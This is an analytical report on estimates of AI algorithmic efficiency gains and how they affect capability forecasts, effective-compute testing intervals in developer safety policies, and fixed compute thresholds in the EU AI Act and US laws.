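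Suppose a developer has to retest a model when its effective compute has grown fourfold. If the developer switches from the old method to the new one without using more compute, effective compute grows exactly fourfold at 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Below that scale, the switch alone wouldn't require a retest. At 10²² FLOP, the same switch increases effective compute 100-fold.

Measured growth in effective compute depends on the baseline, even when the developer's method stays the same. Suppose a developer that already uses the new method trains its next model with 2.5 times the compute. Effective compute grows 2.5-fold relative to the new method but fourfold relative to the old one, because the old method would need four times as much compute to achieve the same improvement. A policy that requires tests at "4× effective compute" therefore needs to state the baseline, since this model would need a test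 only if the baseline were the old method.

Yearly rates also depend on the baseline. If compute grows fourfold a year and nobody invents anything, the new method's A still doubles every year relative to the old method, while relative to itself it stays at 1. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in their projections for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grew larger but didn't otherwise improve. The models' efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but didn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers.

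This makes it uncertain how much of the historical trend came from new ideas and how much from applying a few old ones with more compute. It also means developers with little compute benefited much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, which is less than hardware gained from Moore's law in ten years.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to more than 10²². Over that range, a small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated gain. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% wider or narrower, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is within that range, so the experiments don't show that it was wrong. The finding that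 the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust, because it held in every version of this check.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold total gain, more than twice the figure in the current version of the paper, but the scale-dependent share was already close to 90%.

The totals are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, which covers only 2014 to 2023. The yearly rates are a better comparison and are fairly close, at 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold respectively.

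A more basic doubt is whether the LSTMs were scaled as well as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. If better settings would have let LSTMs improve faster with compute, part of the transformer's advantage comes from the extra research on scaling it. But an earlier University of Chicago project reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and some small tests; Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

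### Replies and evidence from 2026

In his February 2026 post, Ho took scale dependence seriously as an explanation for the fast progress his own study had measured. He agreed that steady improvement could come from scaling up a few innovations. But he objected to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude and didn't want to rely too much on one paper. He also thought Gundlach and colleagues had given too little attention to data.

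Ho's best guess was that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improved about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho found it hard to believe that design changes could explain so much, because the two models have fairly similar structures. But developers had also moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often artificial text, and some trained small models on the output of larger ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute someone else had already used to train the original, so part of the apparent gain came from that earlier training.

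Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, or a halving every nine months, which is very close to Ho and colleagues' original estimate. The gain is hard to explain by scale. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing, and the target loss stayed the same, so reaching it didn't take ever larger training runs.

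The figure doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. Better data may account for much of it, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test changes in data. The figure also measures training time, which some software, such as FlashAttention, shortens without reducing the number of operations. But it suggests that progress at a modest, fixed level of performance has been a good deal faster than the short list of design changes implies.

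Other estimates of how fast methods improve at constant compute differ because they hold different things fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), which uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew with the industry's. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year, with almost all of the gain coming from the switch to transformers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale, or about 9% a year. That is too low as an estimate of progress at constant compute because it leaves out the transformer, which clearly beat LSTMs in small experiments too.

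Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. They gave mixture-of-experts models a constant factor of 2, but two other studies found gains that grow with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates disagree, but both are well above 2.

Scale dependence doesn't explain the most recent progress very well. Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was more likely the cause. He wanted researchers to repeat the experiments with more compute and to measure the effects of data and post-training directly. Estimates from benchmark scores haven't settled the matter either, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few models across a wide enough range of compute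 to test for scale dependence.

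## Estimating algorithmic progress from benchmark scores

Training loss mostly reflects pre-training, so researchers have also estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, which capture some of the gains from post-training as well. These estimates tend to be higher than the 2.8-fold yearly gain estimated from loss data. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated about sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no gain at all) to 50-fold. In the same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave an estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold. Much of the gap between the two arises because the first mainly measures progress in the most capable models, while the second measures how quickly other developers can match those models with less compute.

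### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't show a long trend. Early models all score close to zero on a hard test such as FrontierMath, and recent ones all score close to 100% on an easy one such as WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best fitted

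score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.

This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1. On an easy test, an old model A scores 50% (0 in log-odds) and a later model B scores 88% (2 in log-odds), so B is two units more capable than A. On a hard test, B scores 50% and a third model C scores 73% (1 in log-odds), so C is one unit above B and three units above A.

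The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates with new results. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The current version gives a range of plausible values for each model, and includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI does not use training compute or release dates to calculate the index, so a forecaster can test how the index relates to either one without that relationship being built in. Estimating efficiency requires separate data on compute.

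A single score can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which is image-based. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. If a threshold concerns a single skill, such as hacking, the efficiency gain for that skill could be quite different from the gain for general capability.

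The index may be more useful for noticing that progress has sped up. When the researchers allowed for one change in the trend, capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also reported a speedup in 38% of simulations that didn't contain one, so they recommended using it only to flag cases for further investigation.

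### Extracting an efficiency rate

To get from capability to efficiency, the researchers assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The logarithm here is the natural one. If better methods raise b by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

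They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained the models within each family in much the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. With this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so

exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

which is the central estimate of a sixfold gain. The separate results for the three families, which the paper rounds, show how uncertain it is.

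| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A small change in k has a large effect on the estimated efficiency gain because k enters the calculation twice. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units in a year while compute grows fourfold. With k at 0.20, the extra compute accounts for 0.28 units, which leaves 0.27 for better methods. With k at 0.12, the extra compute accounts for only 0.17 units, which leaves 0.38. The lower k also means that each unit requires more compute. The estimated efficiency gain is therefore about 4-fold in the first case and 24-fold in the second.

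Each family contains only four models, so the estimate depends entirely on the slope fitted to twelve models. The researchers were suspicious of the low k for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The estimated yearly gain depends on the method used. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure lowered the gain to 2.7-fold a year, which is probably too low. A regression of capability on compute and release date together gave 20-fold. In both cases, as with the estimates from training loss, it is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Following the models with the best methods at each date (the highest b), instead of the most capable ones, gave 9-fold.

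### Checking against individual models

The researchers also tried the direct method that Ho and colleagues had applied to training loss, which needs no estimate of k. They used narrow bands of capability instead of a target loss. In each band, they fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. Across ten overlapping bands, the estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

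In a second check, they held compute roughly constant and measured how much capability rose. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 from the fitted model. If k is 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units is equivalent to using about 11 times the compute, so the two direct checks agree fairly well.

A single pair of models can easily distort both direct checks. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that fivefold gain would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The researchers considered the direct checks less reliable than the fitted model and put them in an appendix.

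A comparison over a longer period gives a lower figure. In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The two models used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He estimated that this improvement corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year.

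### MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress

Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, mainly used the direct approach. He wanted to know how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it.

Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, excluding the least certain estimates. The models dated from 2023 to 2025. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

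The slopes ranged from 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also averaged the logarithms, using weights he chose by judgment, and got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where he had few models.

The higher figure depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Without it, the same weighted average would be about 25-fold. That line covers less than seven months and starts with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, and a week of research is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The median is much less sensitive to such cases.

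Some of Scher's assumptions also favour newer models:

- He counted pre-training compute but generally not post-training compute, which he thought was below 10% of the pre-training figure for most of the models.
- He used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort without counting the extra computation it needed to answer.
- Many of the benchmarks test skills, such as using software tools, that developers weren't yet training for in 2023.

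As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on most tests, which implies that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 47-fold a year. But the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index, and Scher estimated that running it cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The two models were about equally capable before the training that turned them into assistants.

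Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. He took the price of using models as slight evidence for a lower rate. He cites a study by Gundlach and others, which found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year and attributed about 3-fold of that to algorithmic efficiency.

### Why catching up takes less compute

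Suppose a leading developer is the first to reach some capability level, using 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the next year, methods across the industry become three times as efficient. If the leader then trains another model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the new model benefits from that gain.

A smaller developer that only wants to match the leader's model from last year gets the threefold gain too. It can also use that model to write or filter its training text, or train its own model to imitate the answers (distillation). Say this reduces the compute it needs by another factor of 4. It also knows which approach worked, and avoiding wasteful choices might save a further factor of 1.5. The smaller developer then needs 18 times less compute than the leader did, or about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so catch-up progress is 18-fold a year, compared with threefold at the frontier.

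Distillation helps the leader much less, because there is no better model to learn from. As with DistilBERT, the savings also exclude the compute used to train the larger model, and a developer starting from scratch couldn't obtain them.

For that reason, the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to have been distilled. Scher objected that this is unprincipled when the question is about catching up, since developers do use existing models to train new ones. He also pointed out that outsiders often can't tell which models were distilled. Including distilled models lowered the estimate only slightly, from 6-fold to about 5-fold.

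### Progress at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample to separate the contributions of compute and better methods. The sample consisted of 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They converted the scores to log-odds and estimated how much of the difference between models came from training compute, the period of release and the developer, treating the remainder as specific to each model.

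Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024), or about 3.5-fold a year. The estimates for the middle and last periods were almost the same, so nearly all of the gain came between the first period and the middle one.

The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimated that extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3. A model-specific effect of −1.3 offset part of this, meaning that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than the rest of the analysis would predict. Because the contribution from compute exceeds the total rise, compute could account for the entire improvement at the frontier.

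Below the frontier, better methods mattered far more. The least compute any major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. A model had passed that score by January 2023, 26 months before the data ends, so these declines work out to roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The 60-fold rate is close to Scher's higher figure, and reasoning models can't explain it.

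However, the smallest model that passes a threshold is atypical. Even after allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. With that much variation, the smallest passing model will keep getting smaller as more models come out, even if methods don't improve. Scher's method has the same weakness.

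### Which rate belongs in a threshold forecast

A forecaster needs the frontier rate to predict when the leading developer will reach a threshold, because the catch-up rate includes savings that depend on someone having already reached that threshold.

Forecasts of how soon other developers will match the leader should use the catch-up rate. Suppose the leader crosses a threshold with 10²⁷ FLOP, and another developer can use only 10²⁵. The compute required has to fall 100-fold before that developer can cross it. This takes a little over four years at 3-fold a year, 20 months at 16-fold, and less than 14 months at 60-fold. A government that wants to know how long only a few developers will have a dangerous ability therefore needs the catch-up rate. A leading developer's claim that its next model will be too weak to be dangerous depends on the frontier rate.

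Scher distinguished catch-up progress from frontier progress, and argued that catch-up progress has the advantage of being directly measurable. The frontier rate depends on how well an old method would have performed with far more compute, which nobody tried. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the catch-up rate itself combines two cases. Some models, such as Grok 3, reached the frontier by using a lot of compute, and a competitor can match them with less compute just by being more careful. Matching an efficient model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is harder, so Shah wanted a separate estimate for each case.

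Shah first claimed that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median was still 16-fold, with a weighted average of 44-fold. Shah accepted that he was wrong about this but still considered the method unreliable. He also agreed that 3-fold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

Later work has not always kept the two rates separate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reasonably uses a frontier rate, citing the sixfold figure and estimating that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It describes this estimate as conservative, and combining the sixfold figure with its own figure of fourfold growth in physical compute would give 24-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain AI development, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the fall in required compute, with the lower end taken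 from the study of pre-training loss and the upper end from Scher. The catch-up estimates are the relevant ones here because the paper addresses the risk that dangerous training could move to small clusters of chips that nobody monitors.

### Contamination and training for the test

Benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. One cause is contamination, in which test questions end up in training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Another is training on material that resembles popular tests. Both problems probably affect newer models more, so an analyst who ignores them will overestimate algorithmic progress. Shah raised both in his exchange with Scher, who agreed they were important limitations.

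The Rosetta Stone paper looked for signs that AI companies train models to do well on particular benchmarks. It fit its statistical model separately to benchmarks on which the companies had reported results and to benchmarks on which they hadn't. AI models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is small compared with capability growth of 0.55 units a year.

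It would matter more for the efficiency estimate, though. If targeting had added 0.12 units within a year, removing that contribution would reduce the sixfold gain to about threefold. The comparison would also fail to detect any practice that raised scores on both kinds of benchmark without making models more useful. In February 2026, Ho judged that targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

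### Undisclosed training compute

All of these methods require knowing each model's training compute, which leading developers often keep secret. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of Epoch's team noted that data on compute was much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Analysts can leave those models out or rely on estimates of their compute.

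Leaving out models without good compute figures can bias the result in either direction. Scher had no good figure for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 might not have been the starting point for a score of 45, and the line would have been less steep. But some of the missing models may be more efficient than any in the data, and Shah expected their absence to make progress look slower than it was.

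Estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. Mertens and colleagues used a third-party figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, while a commenter on Scher's post gave a figure 20 times lower, about 2 × 10²⁶. With the lower figure, extra compute would explain about 1.9 units of the 2.5-unit rise at the frontier, instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest factor but would no longer account for the whole improvement. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that third party, compute remained the main driver of frontier performance.

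Scher's method is especially sensitive to compute estimates that are too low, because it selects the models with the least compute. An early version of his analysis gave a rate of algorithmic progress of about 200-fold a year, mostly because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong. An estimate that is too high does not distort the result unless the model was the first to reach a threshold.

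Scher and Shah also made testable forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold, although he thought the index would overstate true catch-up progress. Scher's 80% interval ranged from 2-fold to 200-fold, and Shah's from about 4-fold to 63-fold. Checking who was closer would require scores from the same version of the index, which Scher expected to change over time, and a reliable compute figure for the most efficient model.

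## What an error in the efficiency estimate does to forecasts, test intervals and legal thresholds

Estimates of annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.8-fold, based on training loss, to 60-fold, for catch-up progress. Choosing the wrong rate moves a forecast date less than one might expect from this range, but it can still use up a developer's safety buffer. The error is most extreme for laws that apply above a fixed number of operations, because a fixed number doesn't account for better methods.

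### From a growth rate to a date

The formula for dating a threshold also gives the time that effective compute takes to grow by any factor K:

years = ln K / ln g

where g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency. As an illustration, suppose a developer's training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, and a capability threshold lies at 100 times the effective compute of its newest model.

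| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Days to 4× | Days to 6× | Years to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 11.8-fold | 205 | 265 | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 25.2-fold | 157 | 203 | 1.4 |
| 16-fold | 67.2-fold | 120 | 155 | 1.1 |
| 60-fold | 252-fold | 92 | 118 | 0.8 |

The 16-fold and 60-fold rates apply to catching up with the frontier. At the frontier itself, the choice is mainly between 2.8-fold, which puts the threshold about 22 months away, and 6-fold, which puts it about 17 months away.

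Five months is a modest error in a forecast that looks almost two years ahead, because training compute is also growing quickly and would bring the threshold closer even if methods did not improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions a slowdown in compute growth as one way its capabilities forecast could fail, and a slowdown would also make the efficiency estimate matter more. If the developer's compute stopped growing, the threshold would be 4.5 years away if efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year and 2.6 years away if it improved 6-fold a year.

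If a forecaster assumes a 2.8-fold rate of efficiency improvement and the true rate is half that, models reach the threshold about nine months later than forecast. If the true rate is double, they reach it about five months early. The second error is smaller, but it can leave a developer without safeguards in place when its model reaches the threshold.

### A test that comes too late

Suppose the same developer has promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and has a sixfold safety buffer, the combination Anthropic chose in 2023. The developer calculates effective compute by bookkeeping and assumes that efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, when the true rate is 6-fold.

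By its own books, the developer reaches a fourfold increase on day 205 and runs its tests. The true increase by then is

25.2^(205/365) ≈ 6.1

which is just beyond the buffer. If the previous model had narrowly passed the warning test at a sixth of the dangerous level, the developer would have crossed that level on about day 203. With correct books it would have tested on day 157, leaving 46 days to finish the tests and act on them.

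If a rule requires a test after a K-fold increase in effective compute, the true increase by the time of the test is K raised to the power ln g(true)/ln g(assumed). This exponent is about 1.31 in this example, so a twofold rule would allow 2.5-fold growth before the test and a sixfold rule would allow 10.4-fold growth. The same error causes a larger overshoot for longer intervals, both in absolute terms and relative to the intended interval.

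The example is plausible, because any true rate above about 5.8-fold a year would exhaust the buffer and the central estimate from benchmark scores is 6-fold. Overestimating the rate only makes a developer test more often than necessary. A developer that assumed 6-fold when the true rate was 2.8-fold would test on day 157, when effective compute had actually grown 2.9-fold, and would run about 2.3 rounds of tests a year when 1.8 would have been enough. So a developer that relies on bookkeeping should use a rate from the high end of the plausible range.

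A strict calendar deadline also helps. Testing every three months, the interval Anthropic set in 2023 to catch post-training improvements, would have limited the effect of the error here, because true effective compute grows only 2.2-fold in that time. In six months it grows fivefold, which uses up most of a sixfold buffer. These figures assume steady growth over the year. Compute can grow much faster within a single training run, so a calendar deadline can't entirely replace the effective-compute multiple.

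### What a performance reading corrects

A developer that estimates effective compute from a model's performance avoids this error, because better methods raise the model's scores even if the estimated rate of progress is wrong. On day 157, the developer would measure a fourfold increase, and the test would come due on time.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both defined effective compute by performance, so the missed trigger is mainly a danger for outsiders who have only public figures, and for policies like OpenAI's first one, which didn't specify the method. But the developer still has to measure often enough. If it plans its first measurement for day 205, when it expects a fourfold increase, it will learn about the 6.1-fold increase too late. Frequent measurement requires tests that take little effort to run. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for testing in stages, for example starting with simple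 multiple-choice questions and running the thorough version only if a model did well on them.

Performance readings still depend on the baseline curve, which becomes less reliable as new models improve. Suppose the curve rises by one unit of log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new model scores 0.6 units higher than the last one tested. The curve then implies that effective compute has grown by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four. But the new model may be well beyond the largest baseline model, where the curve is only an extrapolation. If the baseline method would have gained only 0.8 units per tenfold increase at that scale, it would have needed 5.6 times the compute to match the improvement. The developer would have used most of its buffer while believing that it had just reached the test point. It could train a new baseline family with a better method, but a fourfold increase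 measured against that method is a different quantity, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed.

Benchmark scores also become a less precise measure of effective compute as models approach the maximum score. On this curve, one extra percentage point raises the effective compute estimate by about 10% when a model scores around 50%, but multiplies it by 2.6 between 97% and 98%. At that level, a few faulty questions could determine whether a full round of tests is due.

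Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. If that measure is loss, effective compute is about as crude a guide to risk as training compute, although it sounds more sophisticated. If the measure is a set of benchmarks, developers have to agree on which prompting techniques count. A developer that tested its last model without step-by-step reasoning and its next one with it would measure the change in prompting along with the change in the model. Developers could also cheat by choosing convenient benchmarks or by training a model to do badly on them.

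A forecast date also depends on an assumed growth rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend in its capability scores from September 2024 and found that the forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year. The scores up to that point were sound, but the rate of improvement then changed. The paper deliberately used the least favourable start date, just before reasoning models appeared, so the small error is somewhat reassuring.

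### Laws that count operations

A legislature that writes a number of operations into law locks in the efficiency estimate from when it chose the number until someone amends the law, whereas a developer can revise its own estimate at any time.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

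In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a higher threshold in October 2023, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure.

The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce a capability two years after it first took 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

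| Efficiency gain per year | Capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP | Capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²³ |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that once took enough compute to cross the American threshold can be reached with compute below the European threshold after about 15 months. At threefold a year, this takes about 25 months. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, so two years is a realistic period to consider.

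The European Commission also uses a lower compute threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Commission's working paper with its final guidelines of July 2025, the Commission raised this indicative threshold from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, a model trained with 3.9 × 10²² FLOP could match one that took 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier and still fall below this lower threshold.

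Part of the 16-fold rate comes from developers who train small models on the output of large ones. The Commission has closed some of the legal gap this creates. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that smaller or more efficient variants of a larger model still count as general-purpose if the larger one did. But this rule concerns the basic general-purpose category, which carries lighter duties than the systemic-risk category.

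### Whether to lower the line or raise it

Legislators expected the threshold to go out of date. In a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they described the threshold as initial and said it should be adjusted for changes such as algorithmic improvements. Article 51 lets the Commission amend it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

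It is less clear which way the threshold should move. If the aim is to catch every model as capable as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, it should have fallen to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. If the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the compute used to train them. With that compute growing 4.2-fold a year, it should have risen to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 635, which is how much effective compute grows in two years at those rates.

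The mention of algorithmic improvements suggests lowering the threshold, but "the state of the art" suggests raising it. Heim and Koessler lean towards raising it. They argue that the threshold should keep pace with the most advanced models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of such models, without fixing a date.

They also argue that the threshold needn't fall by the full efficiency gain, even for a regulator concerned with a fixed level of risk. Society may get better at handling models of a given ability, for instance if defenders use them to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. The pace of efficiency gains is therefore an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. Lowering it also brings more small companies and universities under the rules, which raises their compliance costs and the regulator's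 supervision costs.

Article 51 mentions hardware alongside algorithms, but cheaper chips affect how many developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, not what that model can do. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for such a training run cost about $7 million, and the compute a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice were more worried about covering too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider others that don't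 depend on compute, and give providers a fast way to contest the presumption.

Both complaints can be right at once, because a fixed compute threshold can cover hundreds of models that are no longer remarkable and still miss a small, efficient one that is as capable as many of them. Moving the threshold in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. It includes the Digital Omnibus package of amendments but marks no changes to Article 51. Nearly two years after the Act came into force, the Commission had not used its power to adjust the threshold for algorithmic improvements.

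### The case for a crude first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They argue that a threshold should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards they need. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to determine which online platforms must assess their risks.

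Raw compute has practical advantages for that job besides being available before training starts. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It rises with the cost of training, so the regulatory burden falls mostly on companies that can afford it. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason lawmakers chose this measure, and acknowledges that it identifies dangerous models imperfectly.

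Effective compute would account for more efficient training methods, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it. There is no standard way to measure it, and regulators often lack the access and expertise to check a developer's figure. A company that disclosed both figures could also give away secrets, because anyone could divide effective compute by training compute to learn how efficient its methods are. Heim and Koessler consider the measure more suitable for use inside companies, though they think a standardised version could one day serve as something like GDP per capita for AI performance.

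The defence works well for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. Doing so takes time and money but can reverse the mistake.

The two-stage process works less well for models that fall below the compute threshold. A dangerous model below it reaches the second stage, where someone would test it, only if the Commission notices and designates it. Article 51 lets the Commission do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But the leaders of the drafting group warned in July 2025 that nobody at the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules, had the job of watching developments at the frontier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the Commission will depend more and more on these designations.

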